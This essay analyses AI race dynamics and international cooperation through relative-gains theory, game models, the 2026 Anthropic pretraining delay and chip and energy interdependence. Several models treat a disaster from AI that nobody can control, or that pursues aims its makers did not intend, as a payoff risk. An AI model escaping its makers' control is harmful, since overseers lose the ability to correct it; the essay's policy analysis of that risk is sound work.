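Technical standards are easier to keep than most agreements. Once countries share a standard, few of them gain by leaving it, much as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road. Countries disagree earlier, when they choose whose standard to adopt. Australia announced its own set in July 2026, and *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) promises a framework with "our values as the benchmark". If every country sets its own standards, developers may skip the smaller markets. A country that joins a common standard has less choice over the tests, but foreign developers will actually run them.

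Early warning of dangerous capabilities resembles the used-car problem, in which buyers distrust sellers' claims because they cannot check them. Developers know far more than governments about what their models can do. If a government announces that its laboratories' newest system cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, other countries will discount the claim even if it is true, because a government with something to hide would say the same. Joint testers whose reputation depended on being right could provide assessments that other countries would believe.

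Some countries already share warnings. In June 2026, the month of the Medicare breach, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint advice on AI threats. Cyber Daily reports that the agencies are concerned that attackers now need less time to exploit a software flaw once it becomes public, and that they advise patching faster and removing unnecessary connections. These five countries can share warnings easily because they have shared secrets for decades. But the partnership excludes most of the countries that an attack might come from or target.

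Limits on development are the hardest of the four problems. Abiri describes countries that drop safeguards so as not to fall behind, see their rivals do the same, and end up no further ahead and more exposed. In Abiri's view, the extra speed gains them little because followers catch up so fast. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Where they do, a country should adopt them on its own, without a treaty. A treaty matters for limits that would set a country back, such as a delay in training a stronger model. A government might accept such a delay only if its rival did too and someone could verify it.

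### The realist objection

Realists, who regard competition for power and security as normal among states, think Keohane worried about the wrong danger when he asked how a state could be sure its partner would not cheat. Joseph Grieco's 1988 reply, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, pointed out that a partner may keep every promise, gain more from the deal, and later use that advantage against the other state. For that reason, Grieco wrote, the lack of any authority above states holds back cooperation "even when they share common interests".

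He put the point in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a deal gives a state a gain of V and its rival a gain of W, and the state puts a weight k on the gap between them. The deal is then worth U = V − k(W − V) to the state. If V is 4 and W is 6, U = 4 − 2k. A state that doesn't care about the gap has a k of 0 and values the deal at the full 4. At k = 1 the deal is worth 2, and at k = 2 it is worth nothing. Above 2, the state turns down a deal that would have made it 4 units better off. More generally, when the rival gains more, the deal is worth accepting only if k is below V/(W − V).

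Grieco thought k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, was always above zero. He expected it to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when the subject is security, when the state's own relative power is declining, and when the gains convert easily into other kinds of power. Nearly all of these conditions apply to the United States as it bargains with China over frontier AI, but hardly any apply between the United States and Australia. Concern about relative gains also seems unlikely to explain OpenAI's long silence.

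The formula also shows how a side-payment could make the deal acceptable. If the rival hands over one unit, each side gains 5, the gap disappears, and the deal is worth 5 to the state however large its k. The rival gives up part of its gain but still gets 5 instead of nothing. Keohane thought institutions make such side-payments easier. But they work only if governments can measure and transfer the gains, and in AI they often can't. Nobody knows how much China would gain from an American method for keeping AI agents under control, and cautious officials in Washington would guess high.

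John Mearsheimer, another realist, went further in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (winter 1994–95). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that great powers design them to suit themselves and would behave much the same without them. He attributed the popularity of institutions in Washington partly to American dislike of realism. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in "The Promise of Institutionalist Theory" that his view implied a "collective delusion" among policymakers, which would be odd if realist ideas had been as dominant as everyone says. If institutions made no difference, governments would have little reason to put so much money and effort into them. They also argued that institutions can calm fears about relative gains by showing members what the others are getting.

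Their reply answers the claim that institutions never matter. It is weaker against the more modest realist claim that institutions matter least when the stakes are highest, because governments could put effort into trade rules and still ignore any rule that threatened their survival.

### How many rivals, and how costly is war?

Two other political scientists, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell, asked when relative gains matter, which has proved a more useful question than whether they do. Their essays both appear in David Baldwin's collection *Neoliberalism, neorealism, and world politics*.

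Snidal's answer depends on the number of states. When there are only two, a state suffers a relative loss whenever its rival gains more than it does. If a third country stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the first state still gains 4, while the other two gain 6 and 0, an average of 3. If the first state worries about both equally, the deal improves its relative position, and it should sign whatever its k. As more countries join, a gap with any one of them matters less, and a country that stands aside while the others cooperate loses more.

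The result changes if one rival matters far more than the rest. Suppose nine tenths of a state's concern is about its partner and one tenth about the outsider. Its rivals' weighted gain is then 5.4, the gap is 1.4, and the state refuses once k passes about 2.9, only a little above the limit of 2 with a single rival. The United States and China are in a similar position on frontier AI because they hold most of the compute, so Snidal's argument offers them little reassurance. It fits other countries rather well. Japan, Brazil and Germany have no reason to fear that one of them will gain too much from a shared register of AI incidents, and each would lose by staying out.

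Powell argued that even a state that ultimately wants only its own safety and wealth has reason to mind a gap in gains, because a rival might turn its extra gains into military strength and attack. So k, the weight a state gives to that gap, depends on how much a country would lose by using force. If the stronger side could win a war with few losses, even a small lead is dangerous, and states will refuse deals that favour a rival. If war would ruin the winner too, states can accept deals that benefit them even when a rival gains more.

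Using force against another nuclear power has risked enormous destruction, which should leave room for bargains even between the United States and China. AI could reduce that room, because a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, let its holder use force without suffering much harm in return. The closer a government thinks such an advantage is, the less it can let a rival gain from any deal, including one meant to make AI safer. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) argues that arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for the arms. Its neighbours then have more reason to fear it, so they arm too. Spending on military AI could start the same cycle even if no government had changed its aims.

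AI therefore meets the conditions for cooperation in some areas and not in others. A duty to report stray agents would involve many states, fairly even gains and little that anyone could turn into a weapon, so it passes Grieco's test at almost any value of k. Standards come close, although the country whose laboratories write them gains more. Early warning is harder, because a full account of a dangerous capability can also serve as a guide to building it. States will probably disclose that a danger exists long before they share the details. A cap on frontier training meets almost none of the conditions, because two states dominate, the gains convert into military power, and there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. The exception would be a danger that threatened both equally. If the two governments came to believe that racing would leave neither in control of its own systems, a cap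 would benefit them about equally, and k would drop out of the calculation.

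## When does it pay to race, and when to cooperate?

A shared danger can change what each side has reason to do. We can see how using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race for more capable AI or hold back, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, neither pulls ahead, both bear the expense, and each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

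Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the position of the leading AI companies.

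### From temptation to trust

Now suppose that racing can also cause a disaster that costs each country 10, for example because nobody can control an AI system that one of them has built. The probability is 0.15 if one country races and 0.20 if both do, so on average the risk costs each country 1.5 with one racer and 2 with two. A's payoffs change as follows:

| | Without the disaster | With the disaster |
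|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 |
| A races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| B races alone | 0 | −1.5 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 2.5. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is better than −1.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

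In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so a promise from B would not help. The two could avoid a race only if something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In the stag hunt, A prefers to hold back if B does, and races only because it fears that B will race. If p is the probability that B holds back, A expects 3p − 1.5(1 − p) from holding back and 2.5p − (1 − p) from racing. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so A should hold back only if it thinks p is at least one half. Good evidence about B's conduct can therefore determine A's choice, which is why verification is so important to proposals for AI agreements.

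The result depends on how bad the disaster would be. With the same probabilities, the prisoner's dilemma would remain if the loss were below about 6.7, while above 20 it would be better to hold back even against a rival that raced. Between those limits, the greater the loss, the less confident A needs to be that B will hold back. At a loss of 15, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that B will too. But B acts on its own estimate of the loss. If that estimate is 5, B will race whatever A does, so A needs to know how bad B thinks a disaster would be, as well as how honest B is.

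Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt. Like many who want to race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing might attack the project, and even a country that won could lose control of its system, or lose its democracy to the few people running it.

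Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but their argument works only in this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even quite imperfect inspections could provide enough assurance.

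That conclusion depends on how bad it is to be left behind. A country that held back while its rival gained a decisive advantage would be at the rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves count as a worst-case outcome for a state. If the payoff for being left behind in the table above falls from −1.5 to −10, A needs to be about 95 percent sure that B will hold back before it does the same. If the payoff for racing alone also rises by more than half a point, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes both racing and restraint look more dangerous.

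Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could go wrong. An American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement with China would change this decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to less than 10 percent.

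*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes more boldly that racing is in nobody's self-interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. The paper's best argument is that racing is mainly useful for keeping an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, which an agreement could also do. But an agreement does so only if the adversary complies, so a government that distrusts its rival can accept this argument and still race.

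In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI will not make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. The defender can use decoys, act at random and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker cannot test its plan beforehand. If Fearon is right, falling behind would be less dangerous, because a country could still deter an invasion, and it would need less assurance before holding back from the race. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders who feared a rival was close to being able to launch such a strike might attack first, even if the strike was impossible.

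### When the game repeats

Governments choose again every year, so a country can answer racing this year with racing next year, and that threat can make restraint the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma without the disaster, suppose each round has an even chance of being followed by another, so that play lasts two rounds on average. Two countries that always hold back expect a total of 6 each. If A races in the first round, it gets 4, but B then races in every later round, and A expects only 1 more, for a total of 5.

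A single breakthrough could remove that threat. Suppose that racing while B holds back has some chance of putting A ahead for good, so that A gets 4 in every later round and B cannot respond. If the attempt succeeds, A expects 8 in total. Once the chance of success passes one third, A does better by racing. A longer future means that punishment does more damage, but it also makes a permanent lead more valuable, so it deters racing less than one might hope. Even if the game almost never ended, A would race once the chance of success passed two thirds. Later punishment works well in trade, where a government can answer a tariff with its own, but a government that expects to lose the AI race cannot count on being able to punish its rival afterwards.

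*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, models a contest between the United States and China. In the one-round version, cooperation brings both countries the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the contest less stable. Repetition usually helps cooperation, but when a breakthrough is possible, each extra round also gives both countries another chance to win outright.

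Root finds some room for cooperation only after including risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. A 5 percent chance of disaster in each round becomes about a 40 percent chance over ten rounds, so a government that would take the risk once might refuse to take it ten times. Root says only that such risks could create the conditions for an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and both governments would have to anticipate the cumulative risk.

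### Racing to the precipice

A developer in a race also decides how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision in a contest between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

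Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is like the weight that Grieco put on relative gains, in that both measure how much one side minds the other doing well.

Cutting a precaution raises a team's chance of winning but also the chance that its victory ends in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the level of safety at which no team gains by changing its own choice. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, that level is

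s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they hate each other more. They take more when skill matters more than cutting corners, which is what a high μ means. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent.

Surprisingly, more information makes the race more dangerous. For the same two teams, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent if each learns its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also learns the other's. At half the enmity, the figures are still 19 and 23 percent. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners would make the difference, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level equals its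 lead divided by the enmity, so at full enmity a lead of 0.1 brings a 90 percent risk of disaster. By this reasoning, the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models and the public rankings that reveal it are both dangerous.

The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. The model also lets each team choose only once, so no team can use what it learns to reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one.

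### Does more danger slow a race down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm goes further. A firm can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety research.

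They find three cases, much like the three ranges of disaster cost in the stag hunt. When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are stable. When it is high, restraint is stable, but unconditional racing by both firms is not. The boundaries between the cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them.

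If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of that speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint is possible at much lower levels of danger. A government could therefore make restraint easier by paying for safety research, even without a treaty.

In the middle range, two firms can still get stuck in a race that neither wants. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up, while the rival keeps racing. By the time the leader speeds up again, it has lost only 1.5 percent of what it would have earned by racing all along. But a firm that cares only about profit won't accept even that loss unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

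Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If firms use new models internally for some time before release, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. This result need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, because firms here use information to respond when a rival stops holding back, while teams in their model use it to decide how much safety to give up in order to win. Governments may struggle to get one kind of information without the other, since an inspection good enough to show whether a rival is holding back will often also show how close behind it is.

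The collection from RAND and Perry World House contains a similar disagreement. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to cut corners, as he thinks AI companies already do. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the openness Kreps wants could make the corner-cutting worse, unless rivals also had a way to respond to it.

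*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about the effect of danger. Suppose that in the stag hunt the probability of disaster were 0.20 whether one country raced or both did. If its rival raced, A would get −2 by holding back and −1 by racing. Racing would be better by 1 however terrible the disaster, because A would face the same risk either way. The paper finds the same effect in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything, because the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision. A greater danger therefore makes the outcome worse without changing the incentive to race. The paper calls the conditions in which players race even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

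These two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable firm, so a clear leader that slows down protects both itself and its rival. In the preemption model, someone will deploy a dangerous system anyway, so waiting changes only who does it. A country far ahead of its rivals is closer to the first situation, but one barely ahead is closer to the second because its rival will soon reach the same danger.

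### Can talk of a race start one?

In a stag hunt, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do, so a speech can change that choice even if nothing else changes. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will hold back, and then its ministers persuade one another that the chance is only 40 percent. With the payoffs in the table, A should now race instead of holding back. B will notice and have reason to race too, and the ministers will think their lower estimate was right.

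Abiri examines how people use talk of an AI race to argue against regulation, and coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though it never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. In March of that year, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri points out that such language serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

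Abiri accepts that AI competition raises real security problems but disagrees that governments should respond by dropping safeguards. The evidence shows that race talk is useful to people who oppose regulation, but it is weaker evidence that the talk makes anyone race, because governments also judge each other by what they do. If every American official stopped using the word "race" tomorrow, the chip controls would still be in force and Beijing would still draw conclusions from them. Talk probably has the most influence where conduct is hardest to see, such as inside a laboratory that has not released its newest model.

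### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Anthropic had floated a coordinated pause in June. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the leading laboratories would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

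In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model without waiting for other developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying it would last at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security that protects its weights from theft. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Customers could still use its existing models.

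Amodei called a six-week delay to the start of one training run "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Modelling by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gave a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. At that rate, postponing dangerous capabilities by one day takes about two and a half weeks of waiting. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

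Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research and development. This might achieve more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its estimate is not independent of Lifland's. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse.

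The delay does count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever holds back alone. But if it set Anthropic back only a few days, it was a mild test, because a company might accept that and still refuse to fall six months behind. It also offers rivals only modest reassurance, since a developer that meant to race could delay that briefly too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about an earlier Anthropic slowdown. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

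Some of Anthropic's reasons for restraint apply to a company but not to a state. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt the same practices. Customers can have a similar effect. A government that slows its AI programme does not draw recruits away from a rival's army, and it fears for its security as well as its income. The US government could also impose the same delay on all American companies, as Amodei wants it to, but no authority could do this to both the United States and China.

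Amodei acknowledges that his strategy for Anthropic works better if the company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses makes everyone safer only if no rival is close enough to take its place. Amodei's own estimate of how far behind its rivals are suggests that several could soon be close enough.

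Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how China would respond to restraint. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. His plan depends on China seeing a pause as a reason to trust the United States, but China could also see it as a chance to catch up. A six-week delay at one private company is little evidence of how China would respond.

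## How far does national strength in AI depend on the world economy?

A government that chooses to race must still buy much of its equipment abroad, and its companies need foreign customers and investors to help pay for it. These ties make countries interdependent, meaning that each would be harmed if the exchange between them broke down. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity, the harm it suffers before it can change anything, from its vulnerability, the harm that remains once it has had time to find other suppliers, buyers or fuels. A country that loses its only source of a metal might stop production within weeks but recover within two years by opening its own mine. Leads in AI last months, so even a temporary loss can matter.

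### Suppliers

The best AI chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it relies on German mirrors and a light source developed in California. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to feed it data fast enough, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory. At the start of the chain, China dominates the supply of gallium and refined rare earths. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets that position silicon inside chipmaking machines.

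Strength in some of these stages does not make up for weakness in another. A country that can make nine tenths of what a chip plant needs, but not the lithography machines, cannot run the plant on its own. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan, and the Arizona plant also needs Dutch lithography machines.

IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) reports International Monetary Fund figures showing that Taiwan and South Korea account for 62 percent of the net trade in finished AI computing equipment, while the United States and China took more than 75 percent of net imports in 2025. The two rivals therefore buy much of their hardware from the same places, and a blockade of Taiwan would hurt both. The IMF also found that this trade has grown mostly because of higher prices rather than larger quantities. Part of every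 AI budget now goes to a few suppliers as extra profit, which helps explain why the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026.

### Customers and investors

American AI companies earn much of their money abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about half its 2024 revenue outside the United States, mostly from advertising, and that income helps pay for its data centres. Nvidia billed 53 percent of its sales to foreign addresses in the year to January 2025, though some of those addresses belonged to middlemen.

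Suppose an AI developer spends 40 on research, chips and training runs, however many customers it has. It earns 30 at home and 25 abroad, which leaves 15 for its next model. If its foreign income halves, it has only 2.5 left. If that income disappears, it fails unless investors or the government cover the shortfall of 10. The developer can lose up to 60 percent of its foreign income before it makes a loss. But well before that point it has much less to spend on its next model, so its country could lose a technical lead even if the company survives.

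If higher chip and electricity prices raised the developer's costs by a tenth, to 44, it would still have 11 to spare with its full income. It could also survive losing half its foreign income if its costs stayed the same, but both shocks together would leave it 1.5 short.

Foreign income could fall even without a ban, because customers have alternatives. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports that Chinese open-weight models cost less to use than American ones, and that Huawei offers governments data centres, chips, software and training as one package. Huawei has built such relationships in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. A weaker chip can still appeal to a ministry that already knows the supplier and can afford the whole system.

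Foreign investors also help pay for American AI. The IMF expected the technology boom to keep drawing capital to the United States in 2026. MGX, an Emirati state-owned investment firm, is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with the Japanese company SoftBank. The Gulf states are important customers too. The US government has approved large chip purchases by the Emirati company G42 and by Saudi Arabia's Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. Its agreement with the United Arab Emirates combines a planned AI cluster with investment commitments. If relations with these governments worsened, American companies could lose both sales and funding.

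### Energy and the Strait of Hormuz

The war that pitted Iran against the United States and Israel tested the fourth dependence, on energy and shipping. Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027 and that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41 percent more than in 2025.

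The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies. But Gulf producers rerouted some of their oil, other countries pumped more, and buyers drew on their stocks. Economies also use less oil for each dollar of output than they once did. The IMF puts the remaining loss at about 0.3 points. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the first figure is close to the world's sensitivity and the second to its vulnerability, at least for one year.

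The economies of the countries that make AI hardware held up surprisingly well despite the war. South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel, yet the IMF expects South Korea's growth to rise from 1.1 to 3.3 percent in 2026 because demand for its chips outweighs the damage from the war. The United States exports more energy than it imports, so it felt little direct effect. But an oil disruption is a mild test of how much these countries depend on trade, because tankers can take other routes and American or Brazilian wells can replace some Gulf oil. No other company can replace ASML's chipmaking machines.

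The strait also connects energy to investment. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, and those of Qatar and Kuwait by more than 10 percent. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. Such funds can sell older assets to make new investments, so one bad year need not stop them, but a government with a large budget deficit may want to spend the money at home.

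Much of the protection against the energy shock was temporary. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned of "buffers that are now wearing thin". Households have spent savings, governments have borrowed more, and energy stocks are low. A second closure could therefore do more damage than the first.

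### What an AI downturn would do to other countries

The world economy also depends on AI spending. JPMorgan, quoted by CSIS, estimated that AI investment added 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimated that a pickup in technology spending contributed only about 0.3 points over the first three quarters of 2025.

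The two estimates cover different periods and kinds of spending, and imports may explain some of the gap. Suppose an American company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100, but American output rises by only $40. 后 (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* that the IMF stresses the large import content of American technology investment. The higher figure therefore probably overstates what the United States would lose in a downturn, because foreign suppliers would bear some of the loss.

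Trade figures show how much those suppliers could lose. The World Trade Organization found that goods used for AI accounted for 47 percent of the growth in the value of world goods trade in the first half of 2026 (Reuters, *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption*, 2026). The value of all goods trade rose by 15 percent, so AI goods contributed about seven percentage points. The WTO names a slowdown in AI investment as a risk to its forecast. The IMF raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, among other hardware suppliers, because of the AI boom (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). These countries would be among the first to suffer if the boom ended. Even in its main forecast, which assumes that AI demand moderates, the IMF expects Taiwan's growth to fall to 4.3 percent in 2027.

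A downturn could start with disappointing profits. The OECD found that less than 10 percent of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised around it. If investors lose patience, share prices fall, borrowing becomes more expensive and companies postpone data centres. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes another danger the OECD identified. The computing power that a dollar buys has been rising by 49 percent a year, so chips used as collateral may lose value before companies repay the debt. Cancelled data centres would also leave the country with less compute if it later wanted it for defence or research.

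Economists have tried to estimate how much a fall in share prices could hurt the world economy. In an IMF scenario from October 2025, a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit cut world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The OECD's December 2026 scenario adds lasting high energy prices. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reports that this would cut world growth by 0.7 points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, from a forecast of 3.3 percent in each year. A Bloomberg analyst, Ana Galvao, modelled a 20 percent fall in American shares together with a pause in data-centre building. In the model, world output was 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stopped.

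None of these scenarios isolates the effect of AI, because each adds other financial or energy shocks. In all of them, though, the damage would spread far beyond the countries that build frontier models. A country that holds no AI shares could still pay more to borrow and sell fewer exports to its neighbours.

### Kindleberger's stabiliser

An open economy spreads losses as well as gains, so someone has to stop a local crisis from spreading. The American economic historian Charles Kindleberger made this argument in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He concluded that the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Britain, which had done so before the First World War, no longer had the means, and the United States had the means but declined to act.

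Kindleberger wanted a stabiliser to keep its market open to goods that other countries could not sell elsewhere, to go on lending abroad when its own investors were reluctant, and to lend freely to banks in a panic. But imports hurt domestic producers just when they are weakest, and some of the loans may go bad. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs rather than keep its market open, other countries retaliated, and by early 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two thirds. Stability is a public good, and Kindleberger thought that in practice only a very large country would gain enough from it to accept the losses involved in providing it.

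American lending to other countries had already dried up in 1928, because investors preferred the booming New York stock market. The AI boom is drawing capital to the United States again, but the parallel is only partial, because the United States now buys far more from the world than it sells, and its demand for AI hardware supports growth in Asia. After a crash, that demand would fall, and the United States, which usually stabilises the world economy, would be in trouble itself.

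The 2008 financial crisis shows that a country at the centre of a crash can still act. At the peak, the Federal Reserve had lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion so they could supply dollars to their own banks. It took a risk but lost no money on the loans. The lending depended on its willingness to help foreigners during an American emergency, and a government committed to national advantage might not do the same.

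Kindleberger's critics doubt that stabilizing the world economy requires one dominant country. Duncan Snidal argued that a small group could share the task, and Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* partly to show that institutions can keep cooperation going after the leading power declines. Experience with oil gives their view some support. Since the 1970s, members of the International Energy Agency that import oil have had to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and in 2026 buyers drew on stocks while producers in several countries raised output. Advanced chips have no comparable arrangement, and companies could hardly stockpile them for long because they lose value quickly.

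### Economic networks as weapons

A country at the centre of the world economy can also use that position to hurt others. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Businesses tend to use whichever bank, payment system or supplier everyone else uses, so trade and financial networks develop a few very large hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, European law and American pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries banks' payment messages, to disconnect Iranian banks.

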